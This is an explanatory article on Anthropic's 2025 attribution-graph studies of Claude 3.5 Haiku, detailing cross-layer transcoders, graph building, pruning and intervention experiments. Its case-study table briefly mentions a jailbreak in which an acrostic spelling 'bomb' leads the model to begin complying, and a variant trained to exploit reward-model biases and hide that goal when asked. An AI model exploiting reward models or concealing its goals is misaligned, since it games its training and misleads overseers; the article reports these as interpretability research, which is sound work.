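# Anthropic's 2025 attribution-graph studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

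## The two papers and why they compare a model to an organism

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model gets from a particular prompt to a particular piece of its answer. Twenty-seven researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented the technique in two linked papers on 27 March 2025, with their names in a different order on each. They work in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method and tests it, mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling.

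Claude 3.5 Haiku was the light, fast model in Anthropic's range. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced it on 22 October 2024 for release later that month. Willison's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) recorded the release on 4 November, so the "October 2024" that Lindsey and colleagues give is the month of the announcement. The model was a serious commercial one for its day, and Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* ranks it 14th of 80 tracked models at release and 180th of 247 in 2026.

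Anthropic never published the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what a model does, so nobody outside the company could examine its internals and repeat the work. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the model's retirement date as 19 February 2026, and requests to it on the company's own platforms have failed since then. Outside researchers who want to check the findings have to look for the same mechanisms in other models.

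### From text to the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and it produces them one at a time. In a Stanford lecture also called *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Batson illustrated this with a chatbot's stock greeting. After "How" the model predicts "can", after "How can" it predicts "I", and so on until it has written "How can I assist you". Each prediction takes one forward pass, a single run through all the model's layers.

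At the start of the pass, the model swaps every token for a vector, a long list of numbers. At the end it has a score for each token in its vocabulary. The highest score wins, unless the operator has asked for some randomness. Between the two ends lie the layers, and in a transformer (the design that Claude shares with most language models) each layer has two components:

- Attention moves information between token positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. If a sentence begins "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention is what can bring something about Dallas to the word "is", where the model has to predict the next token.
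- The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, small units that each add up their inputs with certain weights and put the sum through a simple function.

Both components add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer can therefore use results from any earlier layer, not just the one immediately before it. For example, layer 20 can use a result that layer 3 added.

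In a sense, anyone who has the model's weights can already describe completely what it does. It turns words into numbers, multiplies matrices, applies simple functions and turns numbers back into words. Batson calls this description tautological. It is true, but nobody can use it to work out what the model will or won't be able to do.

### Why researchers look for features

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time worked fairly well for image models, where researchers found neurons for cars, eyes and edges, but it mostly fails for language models. Batson showed his audience the texts that activate one neuron in a language model, which included computer code, Chinese, mathematics and a mention of hemlock for Socrates. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like these is called polysemantic.

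Ameisen and colleagues say one likely reason is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In a toy model with two neurons and three concepts, for example, concept A could activate the first neuron, B the second, and C both. Each neuron would then respond to two unrelated concepts, so a person who inspected only one neuron would struggle to interpret it. This encoding still works as long as A and B rarely occur together, since that combination would look the same as C.

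The same condition suggests a way to undo the mixing. Suppose that only a few concepts are in play at any one token. Then it should be possible to write the model's activity at that token as a sum with very few terms:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_N d_N

Here x is the vector of activity. The d's are a dictionary of directions that is the same for every text, and the a's give the strength of each direction at this token. Nearly all the a's are zero. Researchers find the dictionary by training a second, simpler network on a huge number of recorded vectors, without specifying which concepts the directions should represent. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of x and penalises the use of many terms at once.

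Each entry in such a dictionary is a feature, a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name. People name features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active and describing what those texts have in common. Some researchers prefer "latent", but Ameisen and colleagues keep "feature" because it recalls the "feature detectors" of neuroscience and suits something that plays a part in a computation.

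Batson's favourite example comes from earlier work on another model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One of that model's features is active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, and when the input is a picture of the bridge. It is also active on a sentence about driving from San Francisco to Marin, which describes a trip across the bridge without naming it. A different feature responds to bugs in program code. When the team suppressed it, the model continued as if the code had no bug, and when they forced it on, the model produced an error report for bug-free code.

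According to Batson, the team was dissatisfied with lists of features because they don't show how the model arrived at "Golden Gate Bridge" or what it does with it next. The 2025 papers try to supply those connections. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary of 30 million features that substitutes for the model's MLP layers. An attribution graph charts how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output.

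### The comparison with biology

Lindsey and colleagues begin by comparing training to evolution, which has produced intricate organisms from simple basic principles. People designed the simple procedure used to train a language model, but nobody designed the complicated mechanisms it produces. Batson says models are "grown, not built", with the architecture as a scaffold, the data as nutrients and the training objective as the sun the model grows towards. In O'Reilly's podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, Ameisen describes a way of studying models that is normal for studying a mouse but strange for analysing a program: researchers look for the parts that become active in some context, switch one off and watch what stops working.

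In this comparison, dictionary methods correspond to the microscope, which first let people see cells. Features correspond to cells, as the model's hypothesised basic units of computation, and the attribution graph resembles a neuroscientist's wiring diagram of a brain. The authors think interpretability hasn't yet found its basic concepts, and they expect careful description of single cases to come before theory, as descriptive science came before many of biology's conceptual advances. Batson contrasts this approach with a series of papers on the "physics" of language models, which treat a model in training as a dynamical system.

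The point about evolution seems sound, and it doesn't depend on any deeper likeness between models and animals. If a simple process can produce something complicated, understanding the process is no substitute for examining the product. The cell comparison is shakier, and the authors warn that cells are well-defined, "whereas our notion of what exactly a 'feature' is remains ..." and changes as the tools improve. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) adds that sparse features are easier to interpret than neurons but are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. Another dictionary could divide the same activity differently and also fit it. It's not clear that a feature has a boundary that exists independently of the observer, as a cell's membrane does.

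The microscope comparison has a weak spot as well. A microscope forms its image from the specimen. Researchers compute an attribution graph from a substitute that they trained to imitate part of the specimen, so they have to go back to Claude itself afterwards and check the result by experiment. (In another way the model is a much easier subject than a mouse, since its makers can read every number in it and run the same input again exactly.)

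### Existence proofs

Because the authors put description first, they also limit their claims. They call the case studies "existence proofs", meaning concrete evidence that a specific mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

If an experiment shows that the model gets from the Dallas sentence to "Austin" through an internal step for Texas, that refutes the claim that language models never take such steps. It doesn't establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku does the same for other cities, let alone that other models do. Readers also can't treat the published cases as typical, because the authors picked them from the minority of prompts on which the method gave them satisfying insight, a selection they call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

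Their wording isn't always so careful. The introduction to the same paper states that the model "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, includes the finding that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". These are claims about how often something happens or what the model does in general, and an existence proof supports neither. Evidence for any claim about frequency should come from the counts that some of the case studies report over larger samples of text.

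### Looking without a hypothesis

A simpler alternative to attribution graphs is the linear probe, a small classifier that tries to detect a concept in a model's internal vectors. A researcher can train one when they suspect that the model represents that concept at a particular point. Lindsey and colleagues grant that this may be enough once someone has the right hypothesis. They justify the more elaborate method by arguing that finding that hypothesis will often be the hardest part, and will get harder as models become more capable.

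They compare the methods by how long they take. With guess-and-probe, every wrong guess adds the time of another test. If the right idea is the twentieth and each test takes a week, the answer takes twenty weeks. A computer can find some details, such as the layer or token where a step happens, by trying every possibility, but other details are too open-ended for that. The attribution-graph approach takes a lot of work at the start, mainly to train the substitute, and little for each prompt after that. When the method works, an experienced person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though the follow-up experiments can take longer.

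The study of rhymed verse best shows the value of this approach. According to Anthropic, the team set out to show that the model does not plan ahead, and found that it does. A probe might also have detected the planned word, but only if a researcher had already thought to look for it at a point before the line began.

The evidence that the method finds things people wouldn't have guessed is weak. The authors believe it does, but they call that judgment subjective, and they did not register their expectations in advance or run a blinded comparison. The method also assumes that the model's activity breaks up usefully into sparse features, and it takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them. People choose the prompts and group the features by hand. The authors aim for a tool with "as few assumptions as possible", and they expect hypothesis-driven methods to remain useful alongside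 it.

### The ten case studies

Nine of the studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study of hidden goals uses a variant of Claude that grew out of work by Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein. Training gave this variant the goal of getting high scores from reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked. Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw like this a "model organism", another term from biology.

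| Case study | What the model received | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | Does the model work out the state first, or recall the answer whole? |
| Planning in poems | The first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it" | Does it settle on a rhyme before it writes the second line? |
| Multilingual circuits | A request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese | Do the three languages share the same internal steps? |
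| Addition | 36+59 | How does it add without writing out any working? |
| Medical diagnoses | A short description of a patient | Does it form candidate diagnoses before it suggests what to ask next? |
| Entity recognition and hallucinations | Questions about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin" | What determines whether it answers or declines? |
| Refusals | Harmful requests | Which internal steps lead to a refusal? |
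| Jailbreak | A phrase whose initials spell "bomb", with a request to act on the hidden word | Why does it begin to comply? |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | Mathematical problems, in one case with a wrong hint | Does its written reasoning match the steps it used? |
| Hidden goals | Ordinary requests, put to the specially trained variant | Where does the trained-in goal affect the answers? |

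## How an attribution graph is built

All ten case studies use the same procedure. After training the substitute for the model's MLP layers, the researchers correct it for each prompt so that it matches the model exactly, calculate how strongly each active feature acts on later ones, discard the weak connections and group what remains by hand. Much of the design is meant to make the direct effect of one feature on another a single number that can be added to others.

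### Training the cross-layer transcoder

In an ordinary dictionary of the residual stream, a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the effect can't be expressed as a simple number. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a way around this in 2024. Their transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, so researchers can replace the layer's neurons with the transcoder's features. It has more features than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. After the replacement, features in different layers interact only through the residual stream, which adds their outputs together.

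Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature writes to its own layer and every later one. A feature at layer 5, for example, contributes to the reconstructed MLP output of layer 5 and of each layer after it, with a separate output vector for each. Training adjusts the features of all layers together. In a per-layer transcoder (PLT), each feature writes to only one layer.

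At each token position, this formula gives the activity of the features in layer ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer, and each row of the encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ is the pattern for one feature. Their product scores how well the residual stream matches each pattern. JumpReLU keeps scores above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. If the threshold is 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 2.1 stays 2.1.

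The features of this layer and all earlier ones then jointly reconstruct what the MLP at layer ℓ produced:

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

The decoder matrix W_dec^(2→ℓ), for example, holds the vectors that layer 2's features add at layer ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the squared distance between the reconstruction and the real MLP output y^ℓ:

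L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

The second penalises activity:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The index i runs over the features of a layer, and the researchers choose the settings λ and c. The function tanh is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the sum is close to a count of active features. The penalty therefore rises when another feature activates but barely changes when a strong feature gets stronger. The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the combined length of the feature's output vectors. Without it, training could lower the penalty without changing the result, by halving every activity and doubling every output vector.

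Ameisen and colleagues want sparse connections between features and a substitute model that works by the same steps as the original, but they acknowledge that neither loss rewards these properties.

They trained CLTs of several sizes for the 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest of each:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
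| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens of training text | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Source of the text | Pretraining data | Pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Active features per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error (0% is a perfect copy) | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, only about one feature in 128,000 is active at a typical token. The reconstruction error is nearly twice that of the small model. The case studies on Claude therefore rely on the less accurate of the two substitutes, while most of the detailed quality tests used the other.

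The team also used Claude to judge how interpretable the features were, in two tests. In one, Claude saw texts that activate each of two random features and had to say which feature another set of texts belonged to. In the other, it saw two prompts that differed in one key respect and had to guess which had activated a given feature. Scores on both tests rose with the size of the CLT. On the 18-layer model, CLTs scored higher than PLTs, and both scored much higher than the model's own neurons, even after the researchers set the neurons' weaker and less interpretable activity to zero.

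Training at this scale takes a lot of compute. For Google's openly available Gemma 2 models, the team estimated that it would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip to train a CLT with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,844 hours to train one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model.

### From the replacement model to a single prompt

The researchers build the replacement model by overwriting the output of every MLP layer with the CLT's reconstruction and leaving the attention layers unchanged. The result is a language model that can run on any text. The simplest test is whether it predicts the same next token as the original model.

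With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To exclude trivial cases, the team had selected prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The match rate on ordinary text is hard to estimate from this result, because the filter removed both easy tokens and tokens the original got wrong. The test is also severe because an error at an early layer changes the input of every later layer. The CLT was never trained on such altered inputs, so errors can build up.

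A model that departs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

- They put the CLT in place of the MLP layers, as before.
- They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the divisors it uses for normalisation, and hold both fixed at those values.
- At every layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction.

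The local replacement model now reproduces the original's activity and output exactly, but only on this prompt. The third step would produce the same match for any substitute, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. If the CLT's output were zero everywhere, the corrections would contain the entire MLP output. The CLT should instead be judged by how much of the MLP output comes from its features and how much comes from the corrections.

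Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. The local model and the original can give the same output on a prompt but respond differently when someone changes a feature. The researchers use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the two models' responses match, and they test it with interventions.

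### Why freezing makes the edges linear

Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives the word "Dallas" a weight of 0.5 when it operates at the word "is". It multiplies the vector at "Dallas" by a fixed matrix and adds half of the result to the residual stream at "is". As long as the weight stays at 0.5, doubling the activity of a Dallas feature doubles its contribution at "is". But the real model calculates the weight partly from the vector at "Dallas", so the doubling might also raise the weight to 0.7, and the contribution would no longer be proportional to the feature's activity.

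Normalisation causes a similar problem. Before a layer uses the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, so changing one feature rescales the contributions of all the others. Once the researchers hold the attention weights and the divisors constant, every route from one feature to the next consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, explains that the code detaches these quantities from the calculation and treats them as constants.

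An attribution graph shows what information an attention head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. It covers the output-value (OV) circuits and omits the query-key (QK) circuits. The graph therefore misses the interesting step when that step is how the model chooses which token to attend to.

### Nodes and edges

One end of the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and error nodes for the corrections that the researchers added back. The other end has output nodes for the most likely next tokens. The researchers include enough output nodes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and fewer than three were enough in the cases they studied. Between the two ends, each active feature has a separate node for each token position where it is active, so a feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes. Error nodes have outgoing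 edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not account for where the missing activity came from.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

e_st = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activity of the source on this prompt and w_st is the strength of the linear path between the two. That strength is itself a sum, over every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads:

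w_st = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ r_t

Here d_s^ℓ is the vector that the source adds at layer ℓ, and r_t is the target's encoder pattern. The matrix J_ℓ is the sum over all routes the vector can take through the frozen model to the target. Each step of a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrix and the frozen attention weight. Routes through the MLP layers are left out because the features replace those layers. Since J_ℓ adds the routes together, an edge doesn't show which heads carried the effect.

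The team wanted linearity because it makes the edges into a feature sum exactly to the input of its JumpReLU. For example, a feature with an input of 2.5 might get 2.0 from one source and 0.5 from another, with no remainder to divide between them.

The activation threshold is still nonlinear. If the threshold in this example is 2, removing the source that supplied 0.5 reduces the input from 2.5 to 2.0 and switches the feature off completely. An edge that supplies only a fifth of the input can therefore determine whether the feature is active, so an edge's size doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

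A program finds all the edges into one node with a single backward pass, the procedure also used in training to calculate how each part of a network affected the result. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of active features. To save time on some prompts, the researchers start at the output and work backwards through the most influential features first.

The part of each w_st that comes from the route through the residual stream, without attention, is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to use these fixed weights to get one wiring diagram for all text, but ran into interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. For a feature of the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games, the strongest fixed connections included those with features for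 calendar dates and car design.

The results improved when the team multiplied each weight by the source's average activity while the target was active. Billiards, sudoku and blackjack then ranked near the top. But this correction depends heavily on which features are active together, and it handles inhibition badly, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active alongside it. A graph for one prompt mostly avoids the problem, because it contains only the features active on that prompt.

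### Adding up influence along every path

An edge measures a direct effect, but a feature can also act through other features. To measure the total effect, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

Take an invented graph with four nodes: the prompt word "Dallas", an error node, a Texas feature and the output "Austin".

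| Target | From Dallas | From Texas | From error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Dallas has a direct influence of 0.3 on Austin. It also influences Austin through Texas, and the strength of that path is the product of its edges, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Its total influence is therefore 0.3 + 0.48 = 0.78. The error node has a direct influence of 0.1 on Austin and an influence of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 through Texas, for a total of 0.22.

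The same calculation for a graph of any size uses powers of A. The matrix A itself contains the paths of one step, A² those of two steps, A³ those of three, and so on:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The expression on the right gives the whole sum with one matrix inversion. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model (in the example, A³ is zero). The row of B for Austin contains 0.78 for Dallas, 0.6 for Texas and 0.22 for error. If a graph has several output nodes, the researchers average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

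The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. In this example it is 0.78. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. It is more lenient because it counts only direct inputs. The Austin node gets 0.9 of its input from non-error sources and the Texas node gets 0.8. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the score is (0.9 + 0.48) / 1.6, or about 0.86.

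Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's activity can be traced to interpretable sources, not whether Claude itself uses the same steps. Because the scores use absolute values, a feature that suppresses "Austin" counts as much as one that promotes it.

### Cross-layer against per-layer features

Ameisen and colleagues used these scores to compare CLTs and PLTs of 10 million features each on the 18-layer model. They averaged over 260 short passages, and the switch from PLT to CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns. For one sample prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they give these numbers:

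| Substitute for the MLP layers | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLT | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two are almost equal in completeness and far apart in replacement. Longer paths are a likely reason. If a fifth of the influence comes from errors at every step, a path of two steps keeps 0.64 of it and a path of four steps only 0.41. On another sample prompt, an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLT. (Even a good score leaves a large gap: a newer cross-layer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness on a set of 100 prompts.)

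The paths are longer with a PLT because models often amplify the same information at several layers, and a PLT needs a new feature each time. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow rapidly from layer to layer, so information from an early layer has less and less influence unless later layers keep amplifying it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for instance, the PLT graph had a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them with features at layer 1 that write to all the later layers. This makes the graph easier to read and makes it less likely that one missing feature will interrupt a path.

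The CLT graph may also leave out real interactions between features. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other across layers. None of this appears in the CLT graph. The authors acknowledge that if the original model does work this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows the danger in a toy model of Boolean logic, where the researchers knew the true steps. The CLT turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The sparsity penalty can encourage this because one feature that writes to ten layers adds at most 1 to the count of active features, while ten successive features could add 10.

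The CLT left out steps in that toy model, so when a case study finds an intermediate step in a CLT graph, that step is harder to dismiss as a product of the method. For the same reason, a graph that shows only a direct route is much weaker evidence that the model takes no intermediate step.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more decoder parameters than a per-layer transcoder (PLT) with the same number of features, by a factor of about half the number of layers, but it needs far fewer features to perform equally well. With equal training compute, the team found CLTs better on some measures and comparable on others. They expect that PLTs, or even plain neurons, would also lead to interesting findings.

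### Pruning

At 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes and more than two million possible pairs. That graph is too large to read, so an algorithm prunes it in two rounds. First it ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. Then it scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target node's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for about 98% of the remaining total. "Circuit Tracing" calls these thresholds arbitrary; they were chosen by hand to keep the graphs manageable. Lindsey and colleagues changed a few details for the Claude graphs.

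This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. To measure the loss, the researchers calculate the completeness score again and count everything they removed as error. In general it falls by about 20%. One prompt, which asks the 18-layer model to finish the acronym of an "International Advanced Security Group", shows how the cost rises as the graph shrinks:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
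|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 loses very little. Pruning from 137 to the default of 55 loses 0.13, which is significant, but a person can take in a graph of 55 nodes. Graphs for longer prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

### Supernodes and reading the graph

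The researchers then label the remaining features. Early layers have many input features, which are active on a particular word or related words, and late layers have many output features, which promote a particular next token. Both are fairly easy to label. The more abstract features in the middle layers are harder, so the researchers also look at which tokens they promote and which features they connect to. An automatic system suggested some labels, but the researchers found human labels more reliable.

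Single features are usually narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. In the smallest CLT, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A larger CLT captures more of the model's computation, but it also splits concepts more finely.

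The researchers manually merge related features into supernodes. Features belong together if they play the same role on the prompt being studied, even if their roles differ on other prompts. Grouped features should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. The researchers tried to automate the grouping with clustering methods, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

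A supernode can contain features that seem out of place. The Michael Jordan supernode in a sports prompt includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name, because it had the same role as the other features on that prompt.

In the published diagrams, the boxes are supernodes and the arrows are the effects between them. Grouping nodes into supernodes is the last simplification and the only one without a score. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure the quality of the groupings, leaving readers to judge them. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour a finished diagram accounts for, because the diagrams deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a sum. A completeness score of 0.70 for a pruned graph therefore does not apply to the diagram drawn from it.

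One of their demonstrations on the 18-layer model shows what reading a graph involves. The prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model gave "DAG" a probability of 99.2%. Since "dag" is a single token in this model's vocabulary, it had to settle all three letters in one forward pass. The graph has three main paths:

- Three features active on "Digital" respond to the word in different spellings and contexts. On this prompt only its first letter matters, so they form one supernode. It promotes features for writing a D in the first of the three places.
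- "Analytics" promotes an A in the second place. The D and A paths meet in features for "DA" followed by another letter.
- "Group" promotes a G in the third place.

All three groups lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, and those features lead to the output. Each group also has a direct edge to the output that goes through attention alone. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the acronym already has an N.

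"National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although the acronym in the prompt already starts with its N. Anthropic's researchers suspect that the word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

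## What counted as a finding

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and Claude may reach the same answer in another way. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of hypotheses. They accept a mechanism once they change some features inside Claude itself and see its other features and its answer change as the graph predicts.

A graph also predicts what an intervention should leave unchanged. When the 18-layer research model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its graph has one route from the name and a separate one from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the supernode at the start of each route in turn. Each time, the score for "basketball" changed a lot and the other supernode changed comparatively little, as expected if the routes run in parallel.

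### Changing a feature inside the model

The basic intervention multiplies a feature's activity by a number M. With M = 0 the feature is off, which researchers call ablation. The team more often used negative numbers. At layer ℓ, the feature s normally contributes its activity a_s times its output vector d_s^ℓ, so the researchers change the output of that MLP layer from y^ℓ to

y^ℓ + (M − 1) · a_s · d_s^ℓ

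With M = −1, this subtracts the contribution twice, once to remove it and once to push the model the opposite way. To suppress a supernode, the researchers do this to all its features at once.

The researchers could also add a feature that was not active on the prompt. To replace Texas with California, for example, they made a graph for a similar prompt about Oakland and found its California features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the group of Texas features and added the California features at a strength they chose.

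Cross-layer features make interventions harder. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its part of that output in response to layer 2. If a researcher adds the feature's vector at layer 2 and lets the model run, layer 3 already responds to the change. Adding the layer 3 vector as well would count the effect twice, and over many layers this overcounting could become large.

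The team's solution is constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Choose a range of layers for the intervention.
3. Run the prompt again. In that range, replace each MLP output with the recorded one plus the planned change.
4. After the last layer of the range, let the MLP layers compute as usual, then measure the later features and the output.

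MLP layers inside the range can't respond to the change, so its effects aren't counted twice. The experiments also hold attention patterns at their recorded values, so they can't show what would happen if the change made the model attend to different words.

In the acronym example, setting the "Group" supernode to −1 times its normal activity cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" became the top output at 85%.

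(The team also describes iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond. It captures more of the effect, but the repeated translation into features and back can produce cascading errors.)

### Choosing the layers and the strength

For each supernode in the acronym study, the researchers tried different end points for the range and used the one with the largest effect on the output. The end point matters because a range that ends too early leaves out some of what the feature writes, and one that ends too late covers the layers where the next features in the chain would have responded.

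According to the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups such as "say DA_", which are in layer 13 and beyond. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink as the intervention extends over later layers. The team found that interventions did work best when they ended before those layers. This check is more demanding than most because it tested a prediction about where in the model the effect would weaken.

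Choosing the best layer still makes the reported effects look larger than typical ones. The researchers can also adjust the strength, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choices "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. The "say _A" group, which consists of a single feature, had only a minor effect on the output at a strength of −1 and a visible one at −5. When the researchers add a feature from another prompt, they often have to make it much more active than it ever normally is.

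The researchers suspect that they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, because if a supernode contains half of the features that represent Texas, setting those features to zero leaves the other half active, while giving them negative values can cancel the effect of the rest. But a transcoder feature never has negative activity on ordinary text, since JumpReLU sets low scores to zero. A strong intervention may therefore put the model in a state it never enters by itself, and the model's response in that state is weaker evidence about how it normally works.

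### Agreement that comes for free

Some predictions would come true even if the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) were a poor match for the model. Suppose the graph has an edge e_st from a source feature s to a target feature t, and the researchers change the source's contribution at every layer up to the one where the target reads. The attention patterns are fixed and the MLP layers can't respond, so the target's input changes by

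(M − 1) · e_st

If the target has an input of 2.5, of which 2.0 comes from the source, M = −1 changes the source's contribution to −2.0. This lowers the input by 4.0 (the model's normalisation can alter the amount slightly) and switches the target off. But the edge was calculated from the same output vectors, attention patterns and target pattern, so the experiment has repeated the graph's calculation inside the original model.

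Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that with attention frozen, the experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects. The experiments are a better test of indirect effects. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, so the informative result is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely.

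Predictions about effects past the intervention layer can fail in two ways. The direct effect may be real but too small to matter compared with mechanisms the graph missed, or the later steps may exist only in the replacement model, which would make the graph mechanistically unfaithful.

Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. The output is easy to interpret, and constrained patching doesn't fix it in advance. Reading it also doesn't require the CLT, whereas measuring the activity of a later feature does. The output is most informative when the intervention is several steps away from it, because suppressing a feature in the last layers that directly promotes "Austin" will usually make "Austin" less likely anyway.

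### Safeguards and gaps

The team fixed the feature labels and the supernode groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention. Otherwise they could have regrouped features until an experiment worked. They also tried to run the validation experiments only after settling on a case study, so that they wouldn't choose cases because the experiments had gone well. (They did choose them because the graphs were informative.)

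These rules leave a lot of freedom. The studies had no preregistration or blinding, so the people who judged whether a result matched the graph knew what the graph predicted. They also made the groups by hand and chose the layers and strengths after seeing what worked. A graph gives a number for every edge, but most of the experiments change a whole group and check only whether other groups become more or less active. Ameisen and colleagues call this level of validation "very coarse".

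The standard is better at confirming a mechanism than at ruling one out, because a failed intervention is hard to interpret. Models often reach an answer by several routes at once, so suppressing a real mechanism may leave the answer unchanged. The intervention may also have been too weak or applied at the wrong layers.

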